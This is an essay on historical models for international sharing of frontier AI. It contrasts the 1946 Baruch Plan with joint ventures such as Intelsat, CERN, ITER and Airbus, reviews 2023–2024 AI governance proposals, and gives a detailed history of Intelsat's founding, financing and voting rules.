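# Intelsat, CERN, ITER and Airbus as models for sharing frontier AI, in place of the Baruch Plan

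## The Baruch Plan and the alternative of a joint venture

In June 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, which would have placed atomic energy under a single international authority. The authority would have owned or managed all atomic work worldwide that could lead to a bomb, and states that broke the rules would have faced punishment. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and both countries continued their bomb programmes.

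Eighty years later, writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) are asking again whether states could share a technology that is both valuable and dangerous. They write about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the newest flagship model from a company like OpenAI or Google. Many of them look further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. A single AGI system could do the work of a tax lawyer, a programmer and a financial analyst. Some of these writers set the Baruch Plan aside and point to projects that states did build together: Intelsat, an organisation for communications satellites; CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France; and Airbus, the European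 aircraft maker. The Americans who drafted the 1946 plan had reasons to ask far more of states than any of these projects required.

### Why the Americans wanted ownership as well as inspection

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. The committee brought in five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power and development agency), the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. The five worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, started from the common idea that states would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would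 check that they kept the promise. The consultants unanimously rejected this as hopeless.

Part of the trouble was technical, because most of the steps toward atomic power are also steps toward a bomb. Atomic energy is a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. A reactor that generates electricity can also produce plutonium for weapons. An inspector in a country with its own atomic industry would have to work out what the operators meant to do with material they were entitled to make. The consultants cited an estimate that 300 inspectors would be needed for a single diffusion plant, a type of factory that separates out the uranium needed for bombs. They doubted that good scientists would want the job. They also thought that a body which only inspected would soon fall behind the science, and that its inspectors could not look for a factory that worked on a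 principle they didn't know about.

The consultants gave even more weight to rivalry. So long as each state ran its own plants, it would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a motive to start secret work. Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed to transfer the dangerous activities from states to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would mine the world's uranium and thorium, own the stockpiles, build and run the refineries, separation plants and large reactors, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do the rest under licence, including running research reactors, making radioactive isotopes for industry and eventually operating power stations. The Authority would lease them fuel treated to make it unsuitable for bombs.

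This arrangement would have made the inspectors' work much simpler. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would have been a violation, whatever its owner intended. It helped that no chain reaction can start without uranium. The consultants admitted that the problem would have been vastly harder if atomic energy had come from clay or iron. However, *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that by the 1950s uranium ore was clearly more abundant than experts had believed, and control of all the mines no longer looked workable.

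The consultants planned for the possibility that a state would break the agreement. The Authority would have had at most a token guard, and any large state could have seized the plants on its own soil. They therefore wanted the plants and stockpiles spread among the nations, so that if one state seized those within its reach, its rivals would have similar ones. They were flexible about the Authority's legal form, writing that it could be a United Nations commission or "an international corporation". A shared company was therefore among their options, provided that it had exclusive jurisdiction over the dangerous work.

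### What Baruch added

In March 1946 President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a seventy-five-year-old financier who had served presidents since the First World War, to present an American plan to the twelve-nation United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept most of the consultants' scheme but added penalties for violations, because he thought a treaty without them would convince nobody. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

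In his speech of 14 June (text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch listed five offences: having or using a bomb, having or separating material fit for one, seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed, wilfully interfering with the Authority's work, and running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms. He wanted punishment to be as immediate and certain as possible. The United Nations Charter gave each of the five great powers a veto over such penalties in the Security Council, and Baruch wanted no veto in atomic cases. He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that the Council could not spend those months debating.

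Baruch proposed slightly less international ownership than the consultants had. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, points out that the consultants wanted the Authority to do the mining, while Baruch would have left mines in national hands under a system of control. The Authority would still have fully managed the plants that made bomb material.

The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full know-how only after the system of control was working and the punishments were in place. Baruch told the commission that a country needs a guarantee of safety, and "more than words", before it gives up its "winning weapons". Weapons of this kind have decisive military value, meaning that the first state to hold the technology could overpower or coerce its rivals. The obvious example is the atomic bomb in 1945, when only one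 state had it. Even then the advantage had limits. Wu judges that the bomb was too destructive to be of much use in the diplomatic contests of the following years, when one country after another in eastern Europe came under communist rule.

The timetable looked bad to the Soviet Union, which would have had to open its territory and submit its own atomic work to the Authority while the Americans still had bombs. Barnard and colleagues had told their own government that if the plan broke down during the transition, the plants would still be on American soil and the United States would be well placed for atomic war.

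### The Soviet answer and the end of the talks

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing bombs within three months, and arrange controls afterwards. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. The Americans objected that, without checks, a state could sign the convention and keep building bombs in secret. On 31 December 1946 the commission approved a report along American lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, did not adopt the report. The talks continued without result until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

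Oppenheimer thought a good part of this failure was due to the plan's design. Summerscales quotes his complaint that the plan was a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement, and reports his view that Washington should have dealt directly with the Soviet leadership at the highest level. If he was right, better terms and diplomacy might have produced an agreement.

Soviet documents make this hard to believe. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on papers from Stalin's personal archive, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Soviets did shift a little in the autumn of 1946, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, though these would have sat within the Security Council's system. Holloway thinks such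 moves were meant to make the Soviets look reasonable and to deny the Americans a political gain from their monopoly. He doubts that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. An old diplomat's recollection is weak evidence alone, but it fits the dates. If Gromyko was right, milder inspections or a retained veto would not have won Stalin over, and neither would shares in a common enterprise that required him to give up the bomb.

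States did create the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Its main work is regulation and oversight, and it does not own the world's nuclear materials as the Authority would have.

### Two ways to share a technology

A joint venture is a project that several states set up, pay for and govern together. It can be a treaty organisation, like CERN, or a company with owners in several countries, as Airbus became. Under Baruch-style control, one international authority owns or manages a dangerous technology everywhere, forbids others to have it and punishes violations. The two differ most clearly on five points.

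| | Baruch-style control | Joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Every state that could develop the technology | Only the states that wish to |
| What is forbidden to outsiders | All the dangerous work | Usually nothing |
| Who enforces the rules | The authority detects violations, and no state can veto the punishment | The members, under a treaty or contract that binds only them |
| What members gain | Safety from attack, and help with peaceful uses | A service, a product or a laboratory that few could afford alone |
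| What happens if a great power stays out | The scheme fails | The venture can go on, with less money and skill, and the absent power does as it likes |

Most of the demands in the middle column follow from the ban. States that have given up a weapon are in danger if even one capable state has not, so every capable state has to join. Some will join unwillingly or in bad faith, so the ban needs inspectors who can go anywhere and penalties that apply even to the strongest members. This is why Baruch objected to the veto, and why Gromyko replied that international ownership would mean interference in the internal life of states.

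A joint venture starts from the benefit it offers its members. When several countries build an airliner together, another country's airliner does them no great harm, and a government that dislikes the terms can stay out without wrecking the project. Members don't have to open every mine and laboratory to foreigners. They can start with a few willing partners and admit more later. This model appeals to writers on AI who want an agreement that governments might sign.

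The two models differ less in the benefits they offer. Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to develop atomic power, supply isotopes and run laboratories in many countries, partly because these things were worth having and partly because they expected able people to join a research organisation but not a police force. Their Authority therefore included a joint venture, and without the ban and the penalties it would look much like the projects that AI writers now admire. A joint venture can also be made more like the Baruch Plan by adding an exclusivity rule, which forbids members, or all states, to do the same work outside it. How far an AI venture should go in that direction is disputed.

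### What would have to be shared

In 1946 the things to control were ore, metal and factories. Citing the historian Alex Wellerstein, Summerscales explains that this mattered so much to Oppenheimer because nobody can make a bomb without uranium, however much they know. A world that controlled the uranium could therefore safely let the knowledge spread.

AI also depends on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run it. A data centre with tens of thousands of specialised processors is expensive and hard to hide, and states could in principle place it under common ownership, much as the consultants wished to do with separation plants. But training produces model weights, the numbers that a model has learned, and whoever copies them has the model. An employee could leave a laboratory with the weights on a few storage drives, taking the result of a training run that may have cost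 a fortune. The laboratory might not notice, because its own copy would still be there, whereas stolen uranium would be missing from the stockpile. The thief would need compute to run the model, though far less than it took to train it.

How much this matters for a joint venture depends on what frontier AI turns out to be. If its value is mainly commercial and scientific, the members lose some money and talent when a great power stays outside, but they can manage without it, as partners in an airliner can. If it has decisive military value, an outside power with its own programme would be in Stalin's position in 1946, with every reason to press on and no rule to stop it. Inside the venture, each member would have to trust the others with a technology that could be turned against it. The founders would have escaped the quarrels over inspection, sovereignty and the veto by leaving out the parts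 of the Baruch Plan that caused them, but Baruch and the consultants had included those parts for a purpose. The main question to ask about the record of Intelsat, CERN, ITER and Airbus is therefore whether a joint venture avoids the problems of Baruch-style control or only leaves them unsolved.

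## Why AI governance writers turned to joint ventures

In the main proposals of 2023 and 2024, most of the writers who brought CERN and similar projects into the AI debate pass over the Baruch Plan, even when they discuss nuclear history at length. None of them rejects it by name, and one campaigner wants to revive it.

### From the Atomic Development Authority to CERN

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) asked which AI governance tasks might need an international body. Its eleven authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. They grouped the tasks under four possible institutions and named organisations that each could imitate.

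| Institution | Its work | Some of its models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Bring experts to agreement on risks and opportunities | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | The International Civil Aviation Organization; the International Atomic Energy Agency |
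| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give many countries access to it | Gavi, a partnership that supports vaccination in low-income countries; the Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank; the Atomic Development Authority |
| AI Safety Project | Gather researchers, compute and AI models for work on making AI safe | CERN and ITER |

Ho and colleagues mentioned the Atomic Development Authority, the body at the centre of the Baruch Plan, only as an example of an organisation that holds a powerful technology. They divided among separate bodies the kinds of work that the Authority would have combined, and they did not propose a monopoly for the Collaborative. They suggested that states might explore control of chips and other inputs in the longer term, through the Governance Organization. They cited a study of the Baruch Plan and its lessons by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe,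 who was also one of the paper's eleven authors, but they did not discuss why the plan failed or whether states should try it again.

The paper cited CERN and ITER as precedents for a fairly modest Safety Project, which would study models that companies had built and agreed to share. It warned that even this could let a visiting researcher copy a model's weights or learn how to reproduce it, and that companies might refuse access for that reason. It suggested limiting the membership and giving researchers only the access their work required.

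Within a year the comparison with CERN had become more ambitious. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) looked at how governments could use chips and data centres to steer AI. One option was a joint "megaproject", modelled on CERN, ITER and the International Space Station, in which states would pool money to build and run a very large computing cluster. The cluster could serve researchers in general, or it could be used for public goods such as clean energy and medicine, or for AI safety. It could also train frontier models, in which case the venture would itself produce the dangerous technology, and its members would have to decide who could use it. They might offer access over the internet from one centre, or send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which Sastry, Heim and colleagues considered an extremely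 hard security problem.

The Baruch Plan does not appear in this passage or in the appendix where Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, although it would have fitted well there. They drew their nuclear lessons from the system that states eventually built, with its inspections, export controls and careful records of nuclear material. They acknowledged that this system developed over decades, largely in response to crises, and remains a patchwork.

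One of the paper's lead authors, Belfield, took the idea in another direction in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He saw a "serious disanalogy" between frontier AI and the three scientific projects, because the projects have no significant military side. He thought a joint project between the United States and China was neither feasible nor desirable, and instead proposed a partnership between the US government, allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. He preferred to compare this to the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme that produced the F-35 fighter with money and subcontractors from allied countries. He mentioned Intelsat and Airbus only in passing, and Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill have since proposed an Intelsat for AGI. He did not discuss the Baruch Plan,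 though he wrote about the Manhattan Project, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

Belfield's proposal still resembles the Baruch Plan in some ways. The partnership would train a model centrally and could then pass it to licensed users in member states, under monitoring. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations in a form unsuitable for bombs. The Baruch Plan's Authority would have leased out fuel in much the same way. Later, chipmakers might sell their best chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively, for a set period. A separate agreement would keep such chips from states without approved safeguards. Belfield stresses that nobody would ban private developers from training frontier models. However, exclusive sales would have much the same effect as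 a ban, because private developers could not buy the chips they need.

Rufo Guerreschi, who writes for the Trustless Computing Association, a group campaigning for an AI treaty, combines the joint-venture model with the Baruch Plan. In the prospectus for his planned *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* (2024), he lists CERN and ITER as models but calls the Baruch Plan "the most appropriate inspiration". The laboratory would be a consortium of states and companies and would need at least $15 billion to start. It would belong to a new intergovernmental organisation that would also ban unsafe AI.

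In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, Guerreschi (2024) blames the Baruch Plan's failure in 1946 on the veto. He proposes that as few as seven states start by agreeing on rules for an elected assembly, then invite the rest to join. His precedent is the US Constitution, which grew out of a meeting of five states in 1786. Richer, more populous and more powerful states would have more votes at first, and China and the United States could join only at the same time.

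Starting the venture without the US and China would let the founders write its charter without asking either country, but both could then ignore it. A different voting rule would probably not have won over Stalin in 1946 either. Guerreschi accepts that the two AI superpowers would eventually have to take part. He hopes early members that control parts of the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, would give the venture enough leverage to bring them in.

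### The reasons for a joint venture

These writers give five main reasons for a joint venture. Some concern whether a venture would work once it existed, while others mainly show that states would find it easier to set up than an atomic authority. Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage, Gillian Hadfield and Robert Trager co-wrote both the 2023 and the 2024 papers, and Belfield co-wrote the second, so the writers' agreement about CERN is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

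Sastry and colleagues point out that CERN, ITER and the International Space Station all involved cooperation between geopolitical rivals. The Soviet Union had scientific agreements with CERN from 1967, and the United States, China and Russia are all members of ITER. These cases are evidence that unfriendly governments can share an expensive project. They are weaker evidence about AI if the governments cooperated because the work had little military value, as Belfield's objection implies.

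The fact that joint ventures exist is also a weak reason to prefer them to stricter forms of control, because the nuclear inspection system exists too. Sastry and colleagues treat that system as proof that states can govern a dual-use technology worldwide. The Baruch Plan has no such record because the Soviet Union rejected it before anyone could try it. That rejection is a good reason to doubt that states would accept something similar for AI, but it isn't evidence of how well the plan's Atomic Development Authority would have worked.

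**Joint ventures share a cost too large for one member.** In 2024 Belfield estimated that a frontier training run cost between $10 million and $100 million and could reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, with the computing cluster typically costing about ten times more. CERN was founded for a similar reason, as particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries. A country that cannot afford to go alone has a reason to stay in the venture as well as to join it.

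The cost argument applies best to middle powers, meaning states other than the US and China with substantial wealth, research or industry. Belfield acknowledged that the largest companies might be able to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, though they would be "betting the company", and noted that investors were already willing to put in tens of billions. Falling costs also weaken the argument. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, an outsider could match a $10 billion model four years later for $100 million, so high costs would only delay a determined outsider, even if they may hold members together at the frontier.

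**Joint ventures offer members gains.** Ho and colleagues think access to the Collaborative's AI could persuade states to accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. The first seven states and companies to join the *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* would receive temporary economic and voting advantages. Such gains can help a venture work as well as start. A state that receives a useful service every year would lose it if it broke the rules and the other members expelled it.

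With AI, though, the benefit that attracts members may also be dangerous. Ho and colleagues feared that a system powerful enough to protect members would be easy to misuse and hard to keep from spreading. They suggested that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. That would make it safer for members, but the offer of access could then no longer influence the states whose AI programmes most worry everyone else.

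**Joint ventures can start with a few states.** Belfield's partnership would begin with a pilot project to train one frontier model. Its members would then decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. Guerreschi's proposal needs seven states. These proposals mostly show that a joint venture would be easier to start than a Baruch-style authority.

Sastry and colleagues extend the argument to safety. They imagine rivals raising their investments in turn, each waiting to see that the others have done the same. The more a state puts into the shared project, the less it has left for a secret one. Suppose a government can spend $100 billion on AI. If it contributes $5 billion, it could still spend $95 billion on a secret project. If it contributes $80 billion, it has only $20 billion left. The small first steps that make the venture easy to start therefore give rivals almost no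 reassurance. They get it only after putting most of their resources into the venture. The reassurance also depends on having the rivals as members, and Belfield would leave China out.

**Joint ventures can suit the leading state.** This is mainly Belfield's reason. He considered decisions by consensus, by one vote per state and by votes weighted partly by funding, as in the International Monetary Fund. He thought all of these risked deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He considered it more likely that the US government would make the decisions after informing or consulting the other states. The computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security, and the United States would have the most access to the AI. The US government would find this far easier to accept than the Baruch Plan, which would have ended its nuclear monopoly.

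The allies have more reason to hesitate. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States denied them a say in decisions and access to the bomb after the war. He answers that allies could complain or withdraw. They would have some leverage, because the Dutch firm ASML and the Taiwanese firm TSMC are essential to the supply of advanced chips. They could also threaten to start their own project. But he doubts that East Asian governments could easily break with the country that protects them from China, so the threat may have little effect.

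The effect on a rival outside the partnership is harder to predict. Belfield hopes China would fear a surprise attack less from an alliance than from the United States alone, because an American president could not easily get so many partners to consent in secret. But he also wants the alliance to have a clear lead and to keep the best chips from China. He thinks a state facing such a lead could submit, negotiate or threaten to escalate. He leaves out a fourth choice, which is to build the technology anyway, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb, because he assumes the rival could not win the race.

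Both papers that discuss a CERN-like project also present it as a possible way to make AI safer. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if every developer needs expensive security and safety testing, one shared site could provide them more cheaply than many separate ones. Members could also stop the work when one of them raised a serious concern. A private company, by contrast, makes choices that affect everyone, though nobody chose it to do so. Nobody has tested whether a shared project would bring these benefits for frontier AI. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that several independent projects might discover better safety methods sooner, and they warn that an oppressive government might gain control of a single organisation and its technology.

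Even the claim that a joint venture would be easy to start depends on what it is compared with. Belfield compared his partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. He ranked it first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility, because several companies already have frontier projects and no alliance does. Sastry and colleagues were just as cautious about their own megaproject. They thought it could be "one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organizations" and said there was no widespread agreement on how to govern it.

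## How Intelsat shared the ownership of satellites

Intelsat began in 1964 as a joint venture of the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and most of western Europe. Its members jointly owned communications satellites and paid to use them. The United States held a majority of the votes until 1973, when it gave this up under a deal it had made to get Intelsat started quickly.

### Why the Americans wanted partners

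The Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957 and the first man, Yuri Gagarin, in April 1961. Two days after Gagarin's flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites. The Americans were behind in manned flight, but they had launched the first communications satellite in 1958 and could expect a quick success with satellites. Kennedy announced both plans to Congress in May. This account comes from Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), which draws on several histories of the period.

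American officials also hoped to win influence in poorer countries. Whoever first gave these countries satellite links would affect what news and television they received, and the officials wanted to draw them away from communism and their former colonial rulers.

The telephone company AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, had plans that didn't fit this aim. In 1960 it had told the American regulator that it wanted to build its own satellite system. The satellites would fly at medium altitude and move across the sky, so the system would need many of them, and expensive ground stations to track them. Most calls went between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anyone else. Kennedy's officials feared a private monopoly that would ignore the developing world and negotiate with foreign governments on its own.

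The Defense Department preferred private ownership of the satellite system, which it thought would be quicker. The State Department wanted a public body that could deal with other governments, and the Justice Department wanted one because it worried about monopoly. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 was a compromise. It provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), that had to build a global system together with other countries. According to *International Satellite Communications and the Law* (Doyle, 1965), about 160 communications companies owned half of Comsat's shares and 130,000 members of the public owned the rest. Each group elected six directors, and the President appointed three more.

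Comsat raised $200 million by selling shares in June 1964, so the United States had both the money and the rockets to go ahead alone. Forethought finds that other countries put no substantial pressure on the United States to share, and that it committed to a joint system before consulting them. But it needed their consent for ground stations on their soil, and imposing a system on them would have made poor propaganda.

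### The bargain of 1964

In February 1964, an American delegation went to Rome to meet a conference of 22 European governments. Its position paper, published in the State Department's volume of official records *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, listed among American aims a single global system under American "political and technological leadership". According to the paper, American bargaining power might be at its peak, because no European country would be able to launch a communications satellite for several years. The paper predicted that the Europeans would let Comsat run the system at first, but would demand assurances about its permanent organisation in return.

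According to Forethought, the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. They did have the advantage of acting together. Comsat wanted to deal with them one at a time, but they refused. In the March 1964 *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*, the State Department's chief lawyer reported that the British and French governments considered the political stake "enormous". The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. They kept the talks out of the United Nations, where they expected developing countries to ask for one vote per state and the Soviet Union to cause delays.

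The Americans had offered the Soviet Union separate talks in February 1963, and the Soviets accepted a year later. Chayes advised holding the talks in June 1964, when the deal with the Europeans would be far enough advanced to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal". According to State Department records of the meeting in Geneva, the Soviet delegates complained that the plan gave the Americans control by basing voting power on telephone traffic and taking little account of television. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

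Intelsat, unlike the Baruch Plan, could go ahead without the Soviet Union, which stayed out and later set up a much smaller system, Intersputnik. Eleven governments signed the agreement on 20 August 1964, and Doyle counted nineteen by the following January.

Intelsat's founding members called the arrangements "interim" and promised to negotiate permanent ones later. This let the Americans settle the early decisions while their position was strongest. The Europeans accepted because they expected to bargain from a better position once their technology had improved.

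### What members paid and what they received

Each government signed one agreement, and either the government or a telecommunications body it chose signed a second, more commercial one. Comsat signed the second agreement for the United States, and the Postmaster General signed it for Britain. The Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reprints both texts. The signatories of the second agreement owned the satellites and their control equipment in shares called quotas, and paid for them in the same proportions. Each country owned its ground stations separately.

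The negotiators estimated that the first satellites would cost $200 million. Comsat, with a quota of 61%, owed $122 million of this, and Britain, with 8.4%, owed $16.8 million. If costs rose further, a member could refuse to pay more, but the others could then pay in its place and take over part of its quota.

Members also paid to use the satellites. The charges covered running costs, the gradual repayment of the money invested and a return on that money. The repayments and returns went to the members in proportion to their quotas. Suppose that repayments and returns came to $20 million in one year, and that Britain, with a quota of 8.4%, had used 10% of the system. Britain would have paid $2 million of this and received $1.68 million, a net cost of $320,000. A member whose share of use was smaller than its quota would have received more of this money than it paid in.

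Members' companies could compete for contracts to build the equipment, and the rule was to buy the best equipment at the best price. The managers spread the work among countries, in rough proportion to their quotas, only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. American firms had most of the experience, so under this rule a French firm could lose to a better American one even though France had paid its share.

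The treaty let members and firms in their countries use inventions made under Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own equipment. This right was narrower than the free access to all inventions and technical information that Forethought lists among the benefits of membership. If a contractor had built one of its older inventions into the work, members and firms could use that invention on fair terms where they needed it. The sharing rule did not cover contracts for rockets, and members did not share the cost of developing rockets. Europeans could therefore learn to make parts for the satellites without learning how to launch them.

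Intelsat's penalties were those of a business partnership. A member that paid late owed 6% interest. After three months it lost its rights, and eventually the other members could treat it as having left. Any state could withdraw on three months' notice if its signatory settled what it owed.

### The arithmetic of the votes

Each country in Intelsat had a quota that reflected how much it was expected to use the system. The negotiators estimated this mainly from international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, they also counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Intelsat's governing committee consisted of the larger members and of smaller ones that had combined their quotas. Each representative had as many votes as the quota they represented. Comsat held the American seat and also managed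 the system under the committee.

Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, but the annex to the treaty gives 61.0%, and Doyle also gives 61%. The difference determines whether the United States could have lost its majority as new members joined. Each new member reduced everyone's quota in proportion, but the original quotas of all the newcomers together could not exceed 17%, so the founders would keep at least 83% of their initial shares. An American share of 61% could therefore fall no lower than 50.6%, whereas 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%. The floor of 50.5% that Forethought reports fits only the figure in the annex.

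| | Votes at the start | Votes if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Britain, France and West Germany | 20.6 | 17.1 |
| Other European founders | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

The committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If it failed, a simple majority could settle ordinary questions, so Comsat could win any of these votes alone. But Comsat could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required representatives with at least 8.5 votes in addition to those of the largest member.

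Fourteen kinds of decision needed a supermajority, including those on the type of satellite, the budget, the charges for use and contracts above $500,000. To pass, they needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. The United States, the largest member, had 61 votes at the start, so these decisions needed 73.5. All the other members together had only 39, so none could pass without the United States. The United States also needed European support, because with Canada, Australia and Japan it had 69.5 votes, four short. Britain, France or West Germany alone could have supplied the missing votes.

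For some of these decisions, the Europeans could only cause a delay. If the committee had not agreed after sixty days, the margin fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5, the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan. The United States could then go ahead without any European votes if all three supported it. This lower margin applied to the choice of satellites for the first global system, and to budgets, contracts and launches in the early programme. Other decisions, such as charges for use, still needed the full 12.5.

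The Europeans' hold on these remaining decisions could also weaken as Intelsat grew. Once non-European newcomers had about 4.4% of the votes, they could have given the United States the additional 12.5 percentage points it needed without Europe, if they all voted together with Canada, Australia and Japan. India, Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria were all parties by the end of 1965. This may never have mattered much, since Forethought notes that the committee took most decisions unanimously.

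### From Early Bird to the permanent agreements

Comsat had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the other countries signed. The satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit in April 1965 and linked North America with Europe. It was geostationary, meaning it circled the earth once a day above the equator and so stayed over the same place. Three such satellites, spaced around the equator, can cover almost all the inhabited world, and ground stations do not have to track them across the sky.

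President Johnson (1964) announced that a system launched in 1966 and 1967 would provide global coverage. Intelsat achieved this in 1969, about two years late but in time for the moon landing and only eight years after Kennedy's speech to Congress.

The talks on the permanent agreements began in the same year. Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that the central question was how to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States". The Americans wanted to change fairly little. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* sets out their proposals to keep Comsat as manager, at least for the time being, and to create an assembly of all the members with only a minor role. Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970. The members completed the text in 1971, and it came into force in February 1973, three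 years later than the target they had set in 1964.

The Europeans got much of what they had waited for. Forethought reports that the new agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the system the United States used. The interim rules had guaranteed the United States a majority, but now it needed other members' votes even for an ordinary majority. Comsat also had to give up managing Intelsat, by February 1979 according to Whalen's *Aerosat, A Case Study of Failure*. Whalen writes that Comsat spent the next three decades trying without success to find a larger role than selling Intelsat's services in the United States.

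The new organisation had four parts. The United Nations Treaty Series text provides for an assembly of governments and a meeting of the bodies that had invested. In both, each member had one vote, and matters of substance needed a two-thirds majority. The third part was a board of about twenty governors, whose votes were weighted by use of the satellites, and the fourth was a permanent staff that answered to the board. Investment shares now followed each member's actual use. Small states had an equal vote in the assembly, but on general policy the assembly could mostly just make recommendations to the other parts.

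The interim agreements worked as both sides had expected. The Americans had control while the members chose the first satellites, and the Europeans gained influence later. The United States had promised in 1964 to negotiate again, but the treaty did not fix the future American share of the votes. The allies had to win the 40% cap in the later talks, when Europe was developing its own satellites.

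### Keeping the armed forces outside

The Pentagon nearly became a partner in the system. According to The Space Review, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, halted a programme of military communications satellites in October 1963 to negotiate with Comsat about renting capacity instead. One version of the plan would have reserved half of a 24-satellite system for the American armed forces.

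Chayes reported that the Europeans' conference had called the idea of a half-military system a "political non-starter", and that Sweden and Austria had flatly refused to join one. Chet Holifield, the congressman who chaired a subcommittee on military operations, also objected. He wrote to President Johnson that the Defense Department had a design ready, and that a sensitive military service should not have to wait while a company negotiated with foreign partners and looked after its shareholders. James O'Connell, Johnson's adviser on telecommunications, warned that the American claim to be building a peaceful global system would look hypocritical.

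After its talks with Comsat broke off in the summer of 1964, the Defense Department built its own satellites. A history published by the US Space Force calls this the first military satellite communications system to enter operational use. Sweden signed the Intelsat agreement that September, and Austria joined the next year. Intelsat could include these neutral countries partly because the United States handled the most sensitive work separately.

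Forethought says that the American military wanted geostationary satellites and that this helped to decide the design. But Holifield described the Pentagon's own plan as a medium-altitude system, and warned that if Comsat chose geostationary satellites, they would not meet the military's specifications. Different officials may have wanted different things at different times, but the design the Pentagon had ready in 1964 was not the one Intelsat later adopted.

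Intelsat's separation from the armed forces was never complete. The 1964 agreements contain no ban on military use. The INTELSAT agreement (1971) excluded military purposes only from "specialized" services, such as navigation and weather observation. The exclusion did not apply to public services, which included ordinary telephone and data links and leased circuits, so an army could apparently rent a telephone line like any other customer. Bromley Smith, a White House official, had earlier passed on a presidential order that American agencies should use the global system whenever possible, as long as national security allowed.

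The American government was far more careful about sharing the technology. In September 1965 it adopted a policy on helping other countries to develop communications satellites, recorded in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (Bundy, 1965). The version that survives in full is *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967). The United States could refuse to export satellites, rockets, detailed drawings or manufacturing methods if another country would use them in a way that conflicted with the single global system. It could refuse to launch a foreign satellite for the same reason. It would encourage selected allies to use American defence satellites, at their own expense, so that they would not build their own military systems.

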